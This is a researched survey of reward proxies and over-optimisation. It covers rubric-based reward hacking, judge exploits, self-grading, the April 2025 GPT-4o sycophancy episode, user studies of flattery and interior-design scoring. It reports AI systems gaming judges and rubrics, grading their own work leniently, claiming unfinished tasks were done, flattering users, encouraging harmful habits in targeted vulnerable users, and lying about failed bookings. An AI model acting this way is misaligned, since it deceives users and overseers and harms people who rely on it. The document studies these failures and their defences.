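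Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log *M*) by only about 25%. Their theory treats optimisation as picking from a series of normal variables using noisy comparisons, much like the selection example above. It implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

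The exact formula is less certain than its general shape. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted about as well as its square root, while growth in proportion to *M* fitted badly. The experiments also used best-of-*n* and reweighted sampled answers instead of full reinforcement learning, and none of the preferences came from humans.

### Gaming a rubric

A policy can learn to score well on a rubric without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, as in the earlier example of averaging judges, but lets the bias differ from answer to answer. Bias that is the same for every answer does no harm because it leaves the ranking unchanged, but training goes wrong when it favours answers that attract more bias. To detect this,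 *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger one. A growing gap between their scores is a sign of reward hacking.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured such a gap in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had a panel of three leading models check the results. At each stage, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

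With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in medicine just as much. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

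The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out important faults. After a model was trained with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred it to the untrained model, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

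The way a rubric combines its criteria can do as much damage. In the earlier example of the woman with a cough, adding up the criteria let a thorough answer beat the one that told her to see a doctor that day. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics that add up weighted criteria, and the model learned to write such thorough answers. Its score on rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which measured whether the answer got the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

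The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

They then grouped the criteria so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it, and added faults, such as delaying urgent care, that cancelled a group's credit. The score on the physicians' criteria rose to 36.8 but remained well below the untrained model's, and the rubric score did not fall. Shortening the answers by 42% made no difference. A language model rather than doctors did all this scoring, though two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

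The result doesn't hold everywhere. In writing tasks, the same two judges almost always preferred the model trained on ordinary rubrics. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested a system that retrieves information and answers questions from it. The gains from training on a rubric persisted when two judges from different model families scored the answers without seeing the rubric.

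### Which flaws does a policy find?

Judge models have some crude flaws. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested them with nearly empty replies such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and some judges accepted these as correct up to 80% of the time. Training a judge on cut-off answers marked as wrong made it much harder to fool with such replies.

But a policy can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the kind of answer that triggers it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), only 19 of 174,760 answers from the starting policy matched any of 14 known tricks. The study also discusses a small judge that failed many tests of its flaws, but that policies mostly did not exploit. They consistently exploited a more accurate judge derived from it. Developers who want to predict reward hacking therefore need to test the policy as well as the judge.

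Searching over prompts can also exploit a judge, without changing the model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic system that rewrote a prompt to raise a judge's score. The judge gave higher scores to explanations with certain keywords, so the system made every explanation begin with boilerplate full of them. An earlier check against human labels had overstated the judge's reliability. The judge's verdicts matched those labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases that its developers had used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

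### A model that marks its own work

If one model writes the answers and also grades them, it can raise its reward by grading more generously. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues tested this at the AI company Cohere. In their example, a request for two mystery novels sets five requirements. A reply that leaves out the authors' names meets four of them and earns a reward of 0.8. The model could raise this to 1.0 by adding the names, or by leaving the reply unchanged and wrongly marking the names as present.

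In the simplest version of the experiment, the model became too lenient in its grading, and its score on IFEval fell by about 19 percentage points over 400 training steps. IFEval uses ordinary programs to check whether instructions were followed, so the model's lenient grading could not affect the score directly. The researchers then trained the model to grade examples with known answers, took several votes on each requirement and penalised overly generous marks. The best run with these changes raised the IFEval score from 73.9% to 77.0% in 100 steps.

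Separate judges worked much better. After 500 steps, training with one raised the score to 84.2%, and a larger judge raised it to 85.0%. Training directly on the programmed checks gave 88.9%. The comparison with self-grading is imprecise because the runs differed in length. But training with a frozen copy of the starting model as judge also produced essentially no improvement, so the model's weakness at grading was a problem even when it could not become more lenient.

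### Work that only looks finished

Flattery in chat models is a familiar case of a policy learning to please its judges. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described something similar in long technical projects. In his experience, mostly with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the models often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't, especially on large tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

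For example, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper's results and run some further tests. It often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so. When he asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it would typically admit at once that it hadn't. Asking another copy of the model to review the work helped, but the reviewer sometimes believed misleading write-ups too. Runs in which the model cheated could look better than honest ones while achieving less.

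Greenblatt suspects that the cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training, and that habits learned there carry over into ordinary use. This is one user's account, not a controlled test. He points out that he gave the models unusually hard tasks and let them work for long periods without supervision, which probably made the problems more common. Leike takes a more favourable view of Anthropic's models, though he too considers alignment unsolved. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree.

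### How well do the defences work?

Stopping training early avoids the decline if the developer knows when to stop. In the medical run with the weak judge, stopping at step 200 would have kept the quarter of the HealthBench gain that the policy later lost. The training judge's scores didn't reveal the decline, because they kept rising until the end or very close to it. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without it. The difference followed the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and indicated a stopping point within 100 steps of the best one. So far this evidence comes from four runs by one team.

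KL penalties have worked less well than developers might hope. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, training with a penalty gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence than training without one and stopping sooner. They warn that other settings might give a different result. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty restored the score on the physicians' criteria only once it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

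Another defence is to train several preference models and use their average or lowest score. Aouad and colleagues list such ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation, and cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Ensembles help less when the models share errors, as is also true of groups of human judges. In the selection example with an error spread of 3, averaging four judges with independent errors would raise the winner's quality from 0.8 to 1.4, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would rise only to about 1.0. Independent errors may be hard to achieve, since the weak and strong judges at Scale AI made the same kinds of mistakes.

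Collecting fresh labels during training also helps. In DeepMind's tower-building test, a second round of feedback raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, although some of that gain may have come from having more data. The curve for reinforcement learning suggests the benefit could be large. If a developer splits a run into *k* rounds and trains a new proxy for each, the predicted gain increases by *b d* log *k*. At the distance where a single run would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of that single run. Gao and colleagues derived the formula by assuming that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but they didn't test it.

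Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion about omitted attributes. In their model, people can guarantee improvement by repeatedly updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time, if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. Stopping the system from affecting anything the proxy omits would also work, but nobody has a reliable way to do that when the omitted things are numerous and unknown.

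A developer could also aim for a target range instead of the highest possible score. With the exact judge that has the rare bug, answers chosen at random from those scoring between 2 and 3 have an average quality of 2.3, however many answers the model writes, whereas the top-scoring answer out of 10,000 is only average. The upper limit is essential. Kwa and colleagues showed that when errors are heavy-tailed, accepting anything above a threshold fails as the threshold rises. When errors are ordinary, though, the range gives worse answers than picking the top score. With normal errors of spread 3, an answer that scores between 2 and 3 has an average quality of only 0.25, compared with 0.8 for the top-scoring answer out of 100.

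The forum post *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* sketches how a system might aim for a target range on several measures at once, such as how many apples to buy and how much to spend. The system would choose among actions, partly at random, to keep the expected results inside the target range, and would adjust the range after each step. The post presents no experiments, so it is not yet clear how much quality a trained policy would lose in exchange for this protection.

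## How are proxies chosen for conversation with people?

Chatbot developers have more human feedback than almost anyone else pursuing a fuzzy goal. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and any of them could rate a reply, abandon a conversation or come back the next day. Developers can use each of these actions as a proxy for good conversation, but each proxy also rewards other things.

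| Signal | What it measures | What else it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two replies a person prefers | Length, confidence and agreement with the person choosing |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether a user felt strongly enough to click | Pleasing the kind of user who clicks, and good news whether or not it is true |
| Return visits | Whether the user comes back | Habit, dependence and problems left half solved |
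| Task completion | Whether a booking or purchase seems to have gone through | Claiming success when the user can't check |
| Expert rubric | Which listed criteria a reply meets | Covering the whole list, even the parts this user doesn't need |
| Simulated user | How a language model playing the user reacts | Whatever that language model happens to like |

Side-by-side choices suit preference models best, but someone has to read two replies to the same request. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come free with ordinary use. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers find these ratings tempting because free data could allow continuous training without paid labellers, and because satisfied users are good for business.

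Most users never click thumbs up or thumbs down, and those who do aren't a random sample. Suppose a style of reply delights 10% of users and mildly disappoints the other 90%. If 5% of the delighted users click thumbs up and 0.2% of the disappointed ones click thumbs down, 100,000 replies get 500 thumbs up and 180 thumbs down. About 74% of the ratings are positive, even though the style disappointed 90% of users.

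### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval in ways the model's developers don't want.

OpenAI published a short account within days and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The longer account describes how the company trains its chat models. The models first learn to imitate good replies written by people or by other models, then go through reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles, and whether users like it. The developers choose the weight of each signal.

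The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, fresher data, and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a frank reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while an agreeable reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs have 20% of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 0.66 to 0.50. If thumbs have 50%, the agreeable reply scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.60. The order flips when the weight on thumbs passes about 43%, even though both signals are working as intended.

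OpenAI's test results before the release generally looked good. Its standard test sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. The company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it did not require models to be tested for sycophancy before release. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

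That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Since the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, its ratings were likely to improve whether or not the conversations did. A trial can detect over-optimisation only if it measures something that training did not reward.

Several of OpenAI's expert testers, whose job was to talk to each new model at length, said that this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

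By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its release process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the review before release.
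- Interactive testing by experts counts for more in the final decision.
- Some releases may have an earlier trial with users who volunteer to give feedback.

The company called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it remains uncertain how much of the damage the thumbs signal caused.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Eighteen months before the update, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a cause of sycophancy in the comparisons used for training (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). They took 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used the labels to predict which reply the crowdworkers had chosen.

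The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

For each of 266 popular misconceptions, the researchers then compared a persuasive reply that endorsed the mistake with replies that corrected it. The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 chose the endorsement over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also generally preferred explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

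This was a severe test because the researchers used only the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts at each endorsement. The crowdworkers didn't hold the mistaken beliefs and weren't allowed to look anything up, so their errors show that they were persuaded rather than flattered. Reinforcement learning against the preference model increased some forms of sycophancy but not others. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

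A newer study from Meta suggests that human raters are less to blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In one check, its verdicts matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of examples. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable reply. The last two columns give the difference between "more" and "less", in percentage points.

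| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equally | Less | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters' overall preference for replies that agree with the user is small, and it is often largest when the user is right. But in Chatbot Arena, where people rate replies to their own questions, the preference is much larger when the user makes an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships. Annotators for Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. A developer can therefore reduce the preference for agreement by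 changing who rates the replies and what they think their job is.

If most users in a dataset are right, a preference model may learn to give agreement a high score, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training a model on the data.

### What flattery does to people who like it

Several experiments have measured what flattery does besides making conversations more pleasant, because if it had no other effect, users' preference for it would be a poor reason to train it away.

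*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is the largest study of personal conflicts. The researchers first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

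They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight turns with an AI that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who got the endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would use the AI again. Across the three experiments, participants rated flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality.

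Both side-by-side ratings and return visits would therefore favour the AI that left people less willing to make peace. But the comparison had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may have come from the criticism rather than the flattery.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or used none. The neutral AI presented several perspectives without taking sides. Compared with the neutral group, people with the flattering AI felt more understood by it, found it more helpful and felt better after each session. But they were less satisfied with their offline social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The effect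 was small, the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance, and the flattering AI didn't change how much time people spent with others.

In its first account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that one remedy would be to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But in the study, satisfaction with the flattering AI itself did not wear off over three weeks. Collecting the same ratings for longer may therefore not help much unless the developer also asks about the rest of the user's life.

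Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people talk briefly to all three kinds of AI, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the flattering AI. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often mentioned objective advice.

Users' ratings can also miss very large differences in reliability. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and tested whether it kept to true answers when a simulated user repeatedly disputed them. It was 81.9% accurate when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree and validate. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions or got its feedback on emails they had written.

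Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings of the strongly flattering version and the ordinary model did not differ significantly. The tasks were about opinions and emails, so participants had little chance to catch factual errors. The finished emails were also of similar quality for all four versions. For such tasks, a developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would see no reason to avoid the version that abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

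More specific questions may help. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated how sycophantic chatbots were, and their scores for highly flattering and less flattering ones differed by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large effect. But Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". People may recognise flattery when asked about it but still miss it while discussing their own quarrels.

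### Scoring a whole conversation

Most of the signals so far apply to one reply at a time, which can mislead a trainer in two ways. First, replies that each look reasonable to a rater can together lead to a bad outcome. For example, a woman who complains about her manager might get twenty sympathetic replies and end the evening by sending a resignation letter. Second, a reply that looks unhelpful can improve the rest of the conversation.

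Suppose someone asks for a speech for her sister's wedding. Reply A is a complete but generic speech, and reply B asks two questions about the sister. A rater who sees only these replies will probably prefer A. In multi-turn training, the developer continues the conversation several times from each reply, with a language model playing the user, and scores the finished conversations. Each reply's reward is the average of its scores. If the conversations that follow A score 5, 4 and 6, and those that follow B score 8, 7 and 6, the reward is 5 for A and 7 for B.

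This approach takes more computation. Scoring one reply with three continuations of five exchanges each requires 15 more replies from the policy and 15 messages from the simulated user. A developer can reduce the computation by giving a single score to the whole conversation, but then it is harder to tell which reply deserved the credit. The simulated user also has to behave like a real one. If it is more patient than real people, the policy will learn to ask too many questions.

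Assistants can also become more sycophantic when they know about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with questions designed to tempt them into undeserved agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A developer who tests only isolated questions will therefore underestimate sycophancy in an assistant that has memory. Without a profile, the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so some developers have evidently made this behaviour rare, at least on tests of this kind.

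Williams and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains on feedback from simulated users who are easy to exploit. They repeatedly updated Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on conversations that these users had marked with a thumbs up or down. In one setting, users asked for help with a harmful habit and rewarded encouragement. In another, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error.

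The original model behaved well in nearly all cases. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and violence, and it told users that failed bookings had succeeded. In a further test, only 2% of the users seeking advice rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This policy earns the highest reward because each group gets the response it likes.

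Such a model is hard to detect. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with vulnerable users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three-quarters of the mix. When the researchers used a judge model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant in the booking task stopped lying about the ticket but began to talk users out of the trip.

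The researchers wrote the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. The conversations were also only one or two turns long. When the team tried up to ten, training became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. Still, the experiment identifies a risk that mostly doesn't arise with paid raters, because a policy usually has no information about the labeller who will judge its reply. It may have a lot of information about a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down.

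### Replacing approval with criteria

A developer can have a judge model grade replies against a rubric instead of relying on approval, but this only helps if the rubric doesn't reward flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony favoured replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

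They trained a small model on each rubric, and another on a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the attractive values gave undeserved agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The effect is modest, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. When they chose twenty values at random, some increased undeserved agreement relative to their opposites and others reduced it. So a developer should check what each rubric rewards, even if its name sounds harmless.

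OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, takes its criteria from experts. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, most generated by language models. For these, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging the assistant's next reply. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative values for things a reply should not do. A judge model, GPT-4.1, determines which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

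Negative criteria can catch some errors that a list of good qualities misses. Suppose the rubric for the woman who coughed up blood gives 10 points for telling her to see a doctor today, 5 for listing possible causes, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and −10 for saying she can safely wait. A reply that does all four scores 8/18, or 0.44, while a short reply that only tells her to see a doctor today scores 10/18, or 0.56. Without the negative criterion, the contradictory reply would have received full marks. But the rubric includes that penalty only if a physician thought of the mistake in advance.

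To test the judge model, OpenAI compared its verdicts with those of physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. The judge scored 0.71 on macro F1, which gives equal weight to detecting met and unmet criteria and equals 1 for perfect agreement. In five of the seven subject areas, it matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did. This is good evidence that the judge can stand in for a typical physician on shared criteria, but weaker evidence about the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

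HealthBench grades only one reply in each conversation, so it can't measure how well an assistant responds when the user objects, misunderstands or mentions a symptom late. It also doesn't track what people do with the advice. A reply can get full marks for telling the woman to see a doctor today even if its tone would lead her to delay going.

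## How are proxies chosen for interior design?

Since 2011, researchers have scored furnished rooms using formulas based on designers' advice, similarity to existing rooms, judge models, and people's judgments. The physical part of the problem has turned out to be much easier than the part that depends on taste.

### Designers' advice as a formula

In 2011, Merrell, Schkufza and colleagues, in *Interactive Furniture Layout Using Interior Design Guidelines*, turned advice from manuals and four professional designers into a cost function, in which a lower cost means a better layout. Its main terms are:

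- **Clearance:** furniture has enough free space around it, such as 30 inches in front of a seat.
- **Circulation:** a person can walk to every part of the room.
- **Conversation:** seats are four to eight feet apart and face each other.
- **Balance:** the average position of the furniture, weighted by size, is near the centre of the room.
- **Alignment:** pieces are parallel or at right angles to each other and to the walls.
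- **Focal point:** seats face something prominent, such as a fireplace, and are symmetrical around it.

The total cost is a weighted sum. The researchers set the weights by experiment, from 1 for circulation to 4 for facing the focal point. Halving or doubling a weight mainly changed the order of the program's suggestions.

The program searches for good layouts by randomly moving or turning one piece of furniture, or swapping two. It always keeps a change that lowers the cost, and keeps one that raises the cost by Δ with probability exp(−βΔ). With β = 1, for example, it accepts an increase of 0.7 about half the time. Accepting some worse layouts helps it escape arrangements that no single small change can improve.

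Eighteen students with no design training arranged up to five rooms each, sometimes with the program's suggestions and sometimes without. Two professional designers then compared pictures of the layouts without knowing which had been made with suggestions. They could choose either layout or neither, and they preferred the one made with suggestions in 46% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the room. The preference was statistically significant in four of the five rooms.

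However, both judges were among the designers whose advice went into the formula, so they may have favoured rooms that followed it. The students also kept adjusting the furniture after accepting a suggestion, so the study tested people working with the formula, not the formula alone.

In *Make it Home*, also from 2011, Yu, Yeung and colleagues tested layouts that came directly from a program. Their formula covers access to furniture, a clear view of objects such as the television, and paths between doors. It also includes typical distances and angles taken from five example rooms of each kind. They too chose the weights by hand and searched by random changes, accepting fewer changes that worsened the score as the search went on.

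Twenty-five volunteers compared pictures of the program's layouts with a human designer's and chose the room they would rather live in, work in or visit. Only 3 of the 21 generated layouts differed significantly from the designer's in popularity, but a second analysis found evidence of no difference for just 10. It found evidence of a difference for 6 and was inconclusive for 5. Yu and colleagues aimed only to make the rooms functional and thought aesthetics were best left to professionals.

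### A higher score for the worse room

Suppose a living room is 14 feet deep and has three armchairs and a fireplace in the middle of one wall. In layout A, the chairs stand in a row seven feet from the fireplace wall and four feet apart, all facing the wall, as in a waiting room. In layout B, one chair faces the fire from nine feet away. The other two stand six feet from the wall, three and a half feet to either side of the fire, and turn inwards by 45 degrees. Most people would probably choose B.

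The table gives both layouts' scores on four terms. The formulas and weights are from Merrell and colleagues, with the signs reversed so that higher is better. The conversation term adds 1 for each pair of chairs four to eight feet apart. The alignment term adds cos(4θ) for each pair, where θ is the angle between the two chairs, so a pair gets 1 if the chairs are parallel or at right angles and −1 if they are at 45 degrees. For each chair, the focal-point term adds the cosine of the angle between the direction the chair faces and the direction of the fire. The balance term subtracts the distance in feet between the chairs' average position and the centre of the room.

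| Term | Weight | A: row | B: angled chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation distance | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Alignment | 2.5 | 3 | −1 |
| Focal point | 4 | 2.74 | 2.93 |
| Balance | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 24.4 | 15.2 |

The row wins because B loses four points for alignment when two chairs are turned inwards. The full formula also rewards chairs for facing each other, which narrows the gap, but the row still wins by 30.4 to 28.2. A square U, with the two side chairs directly facing each other, would score 41.1 on the same five terms. The search would therefore choose the U over the waiting-room row, but it would still rank the angled chairs last.

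A developer could fix this case by relaxing the alignment term for armchairs, but other cases would need other fixes. Merrell and colleagues advise against trying to encode everything professional designers know. They say designers have recognisable styles that don't seem easy to express in formulas, and suggest learning the styles from examples.

### Resemblance to other rooms

A developer with a collection of furnished rooms can reward a system for producing similar ones. The usual measure of similarity is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A vision network extracts numerical features from pictures of the generated rooms and of the collection, and FID compares the averages and spreads of those features. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

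FID scores a whole set of rooms, so a client can't use it to judge one particular room. Like rewards for closeness to a reference answer, it favours typical results, so excellent but unusual rooms could score worse than ordinary ones. *SceneEval* (2025) adds that a poor FID doesn't show whether the problem is the layout, the look of the furniture or something else.

FID also depends on who designed the rooms in the reference collection. *OptiScene* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combined 7,306 layouts from an existing dataset with 9,360 generated by another program. About 55% of that program's rooms had flaws, such as too little furniture or objects facing the wrong way, so the team discarded some and corrected others by hand. On the new part of the test set, a good FID therefore means resembling rooms that a program designed and people sometimes corrected.

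Their system had the best FID of the methods they compared for every type of room. But only 75% of its bedrooms, 50% of its living rooms and 30% of its kitchens were free of collisions and other serious faults. (The paper mentions 50 layouts per type, but 75% of 50 isn't a whole number, so the sample sizes are uncertain.)

### Checking for collisions and reach

Reinforcement learning can target such faults directly. *Learning an Interior Layout Policy in a Domain Specific Language Action Space* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on programmed checks. These penalise furniture that overlaps, extends beyond the room, blocks a door or can't be reached. They also penalise tall cabinets in front of windows, and another check covers common design principles.

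The easiest way to avoid collisions is to leave the room almost empty. Lu and colleagues therefore multiply the collision and reachability rewards by the number of pieces of furniture divided by seven, up to a maximum of 1. A bedroom containing only a bed gets at most 0.14 on each. This stops the policy from exploiting the checks, but it also gives fuller rooms higher scores. A bedroom with four pieces of furniture can't score above 0.57 on either check, however well it suits a client who wants a bare room.

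By 2026, some systems had nearly eliminated collisions. Noh, Lee and Kang (2026) compared their system, PreferenceScene, with six others that furnish rooms from written instructions. In rooms by R3L, one of the six, 1.4% of objects collided, compared with 2.8% in rooms by PreferenceScene. Yet 20 participants who compared rooms by these two systems judged PreferenceScene's better designed 79% of the time. Once nearly everything fits, removing the last few collisions makes little difference to how much people like a room.

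### Judging from pictures

A judge model that accepts images can score qualities such as colour and atmosphere. Pan and Liu (2025), in *MetaSpatial*, had GPT-4o grade pictures of each room from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including realism, function and aesthetics. They divided the total by 50 and combined it with programmed checks:

reward = GPT-4o's score + 0.5 × format score − 0.2 × share of objects colliding − 0.2 × share breaking spatial constraints

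With these weights, removing every collision from a room where all the objects collide adds 0.2 to the reward, the same as ten more points out of 50 from GPT-4o. Training a model with 7 billion parameters raised the score GPT-4o gave its rooms from 0.35 to 0.58 and cut collisions from 38.2% to 13.7%. But the share of objects that broke a spatial constraint, for example by extending beyond the room, fell only from 95.5% to 76.2%. About 60% of the gain in total reward came from GPT-4o's score. Because GPT-4o also supplied the training signal, the higher score is weak evidence that people would like the rooms better.

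Noh and colleagues checked a different judge model against human ratings. Their 20 participants rated a sample of 40 rooms from all seven systems, and the researchers compared these ratings with the judge's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Quality | Judge model and people | Two halves of the participants |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | 0.17 | 0.53 |
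| Functionality | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Following the instructions | 0.36 | 0.48 |

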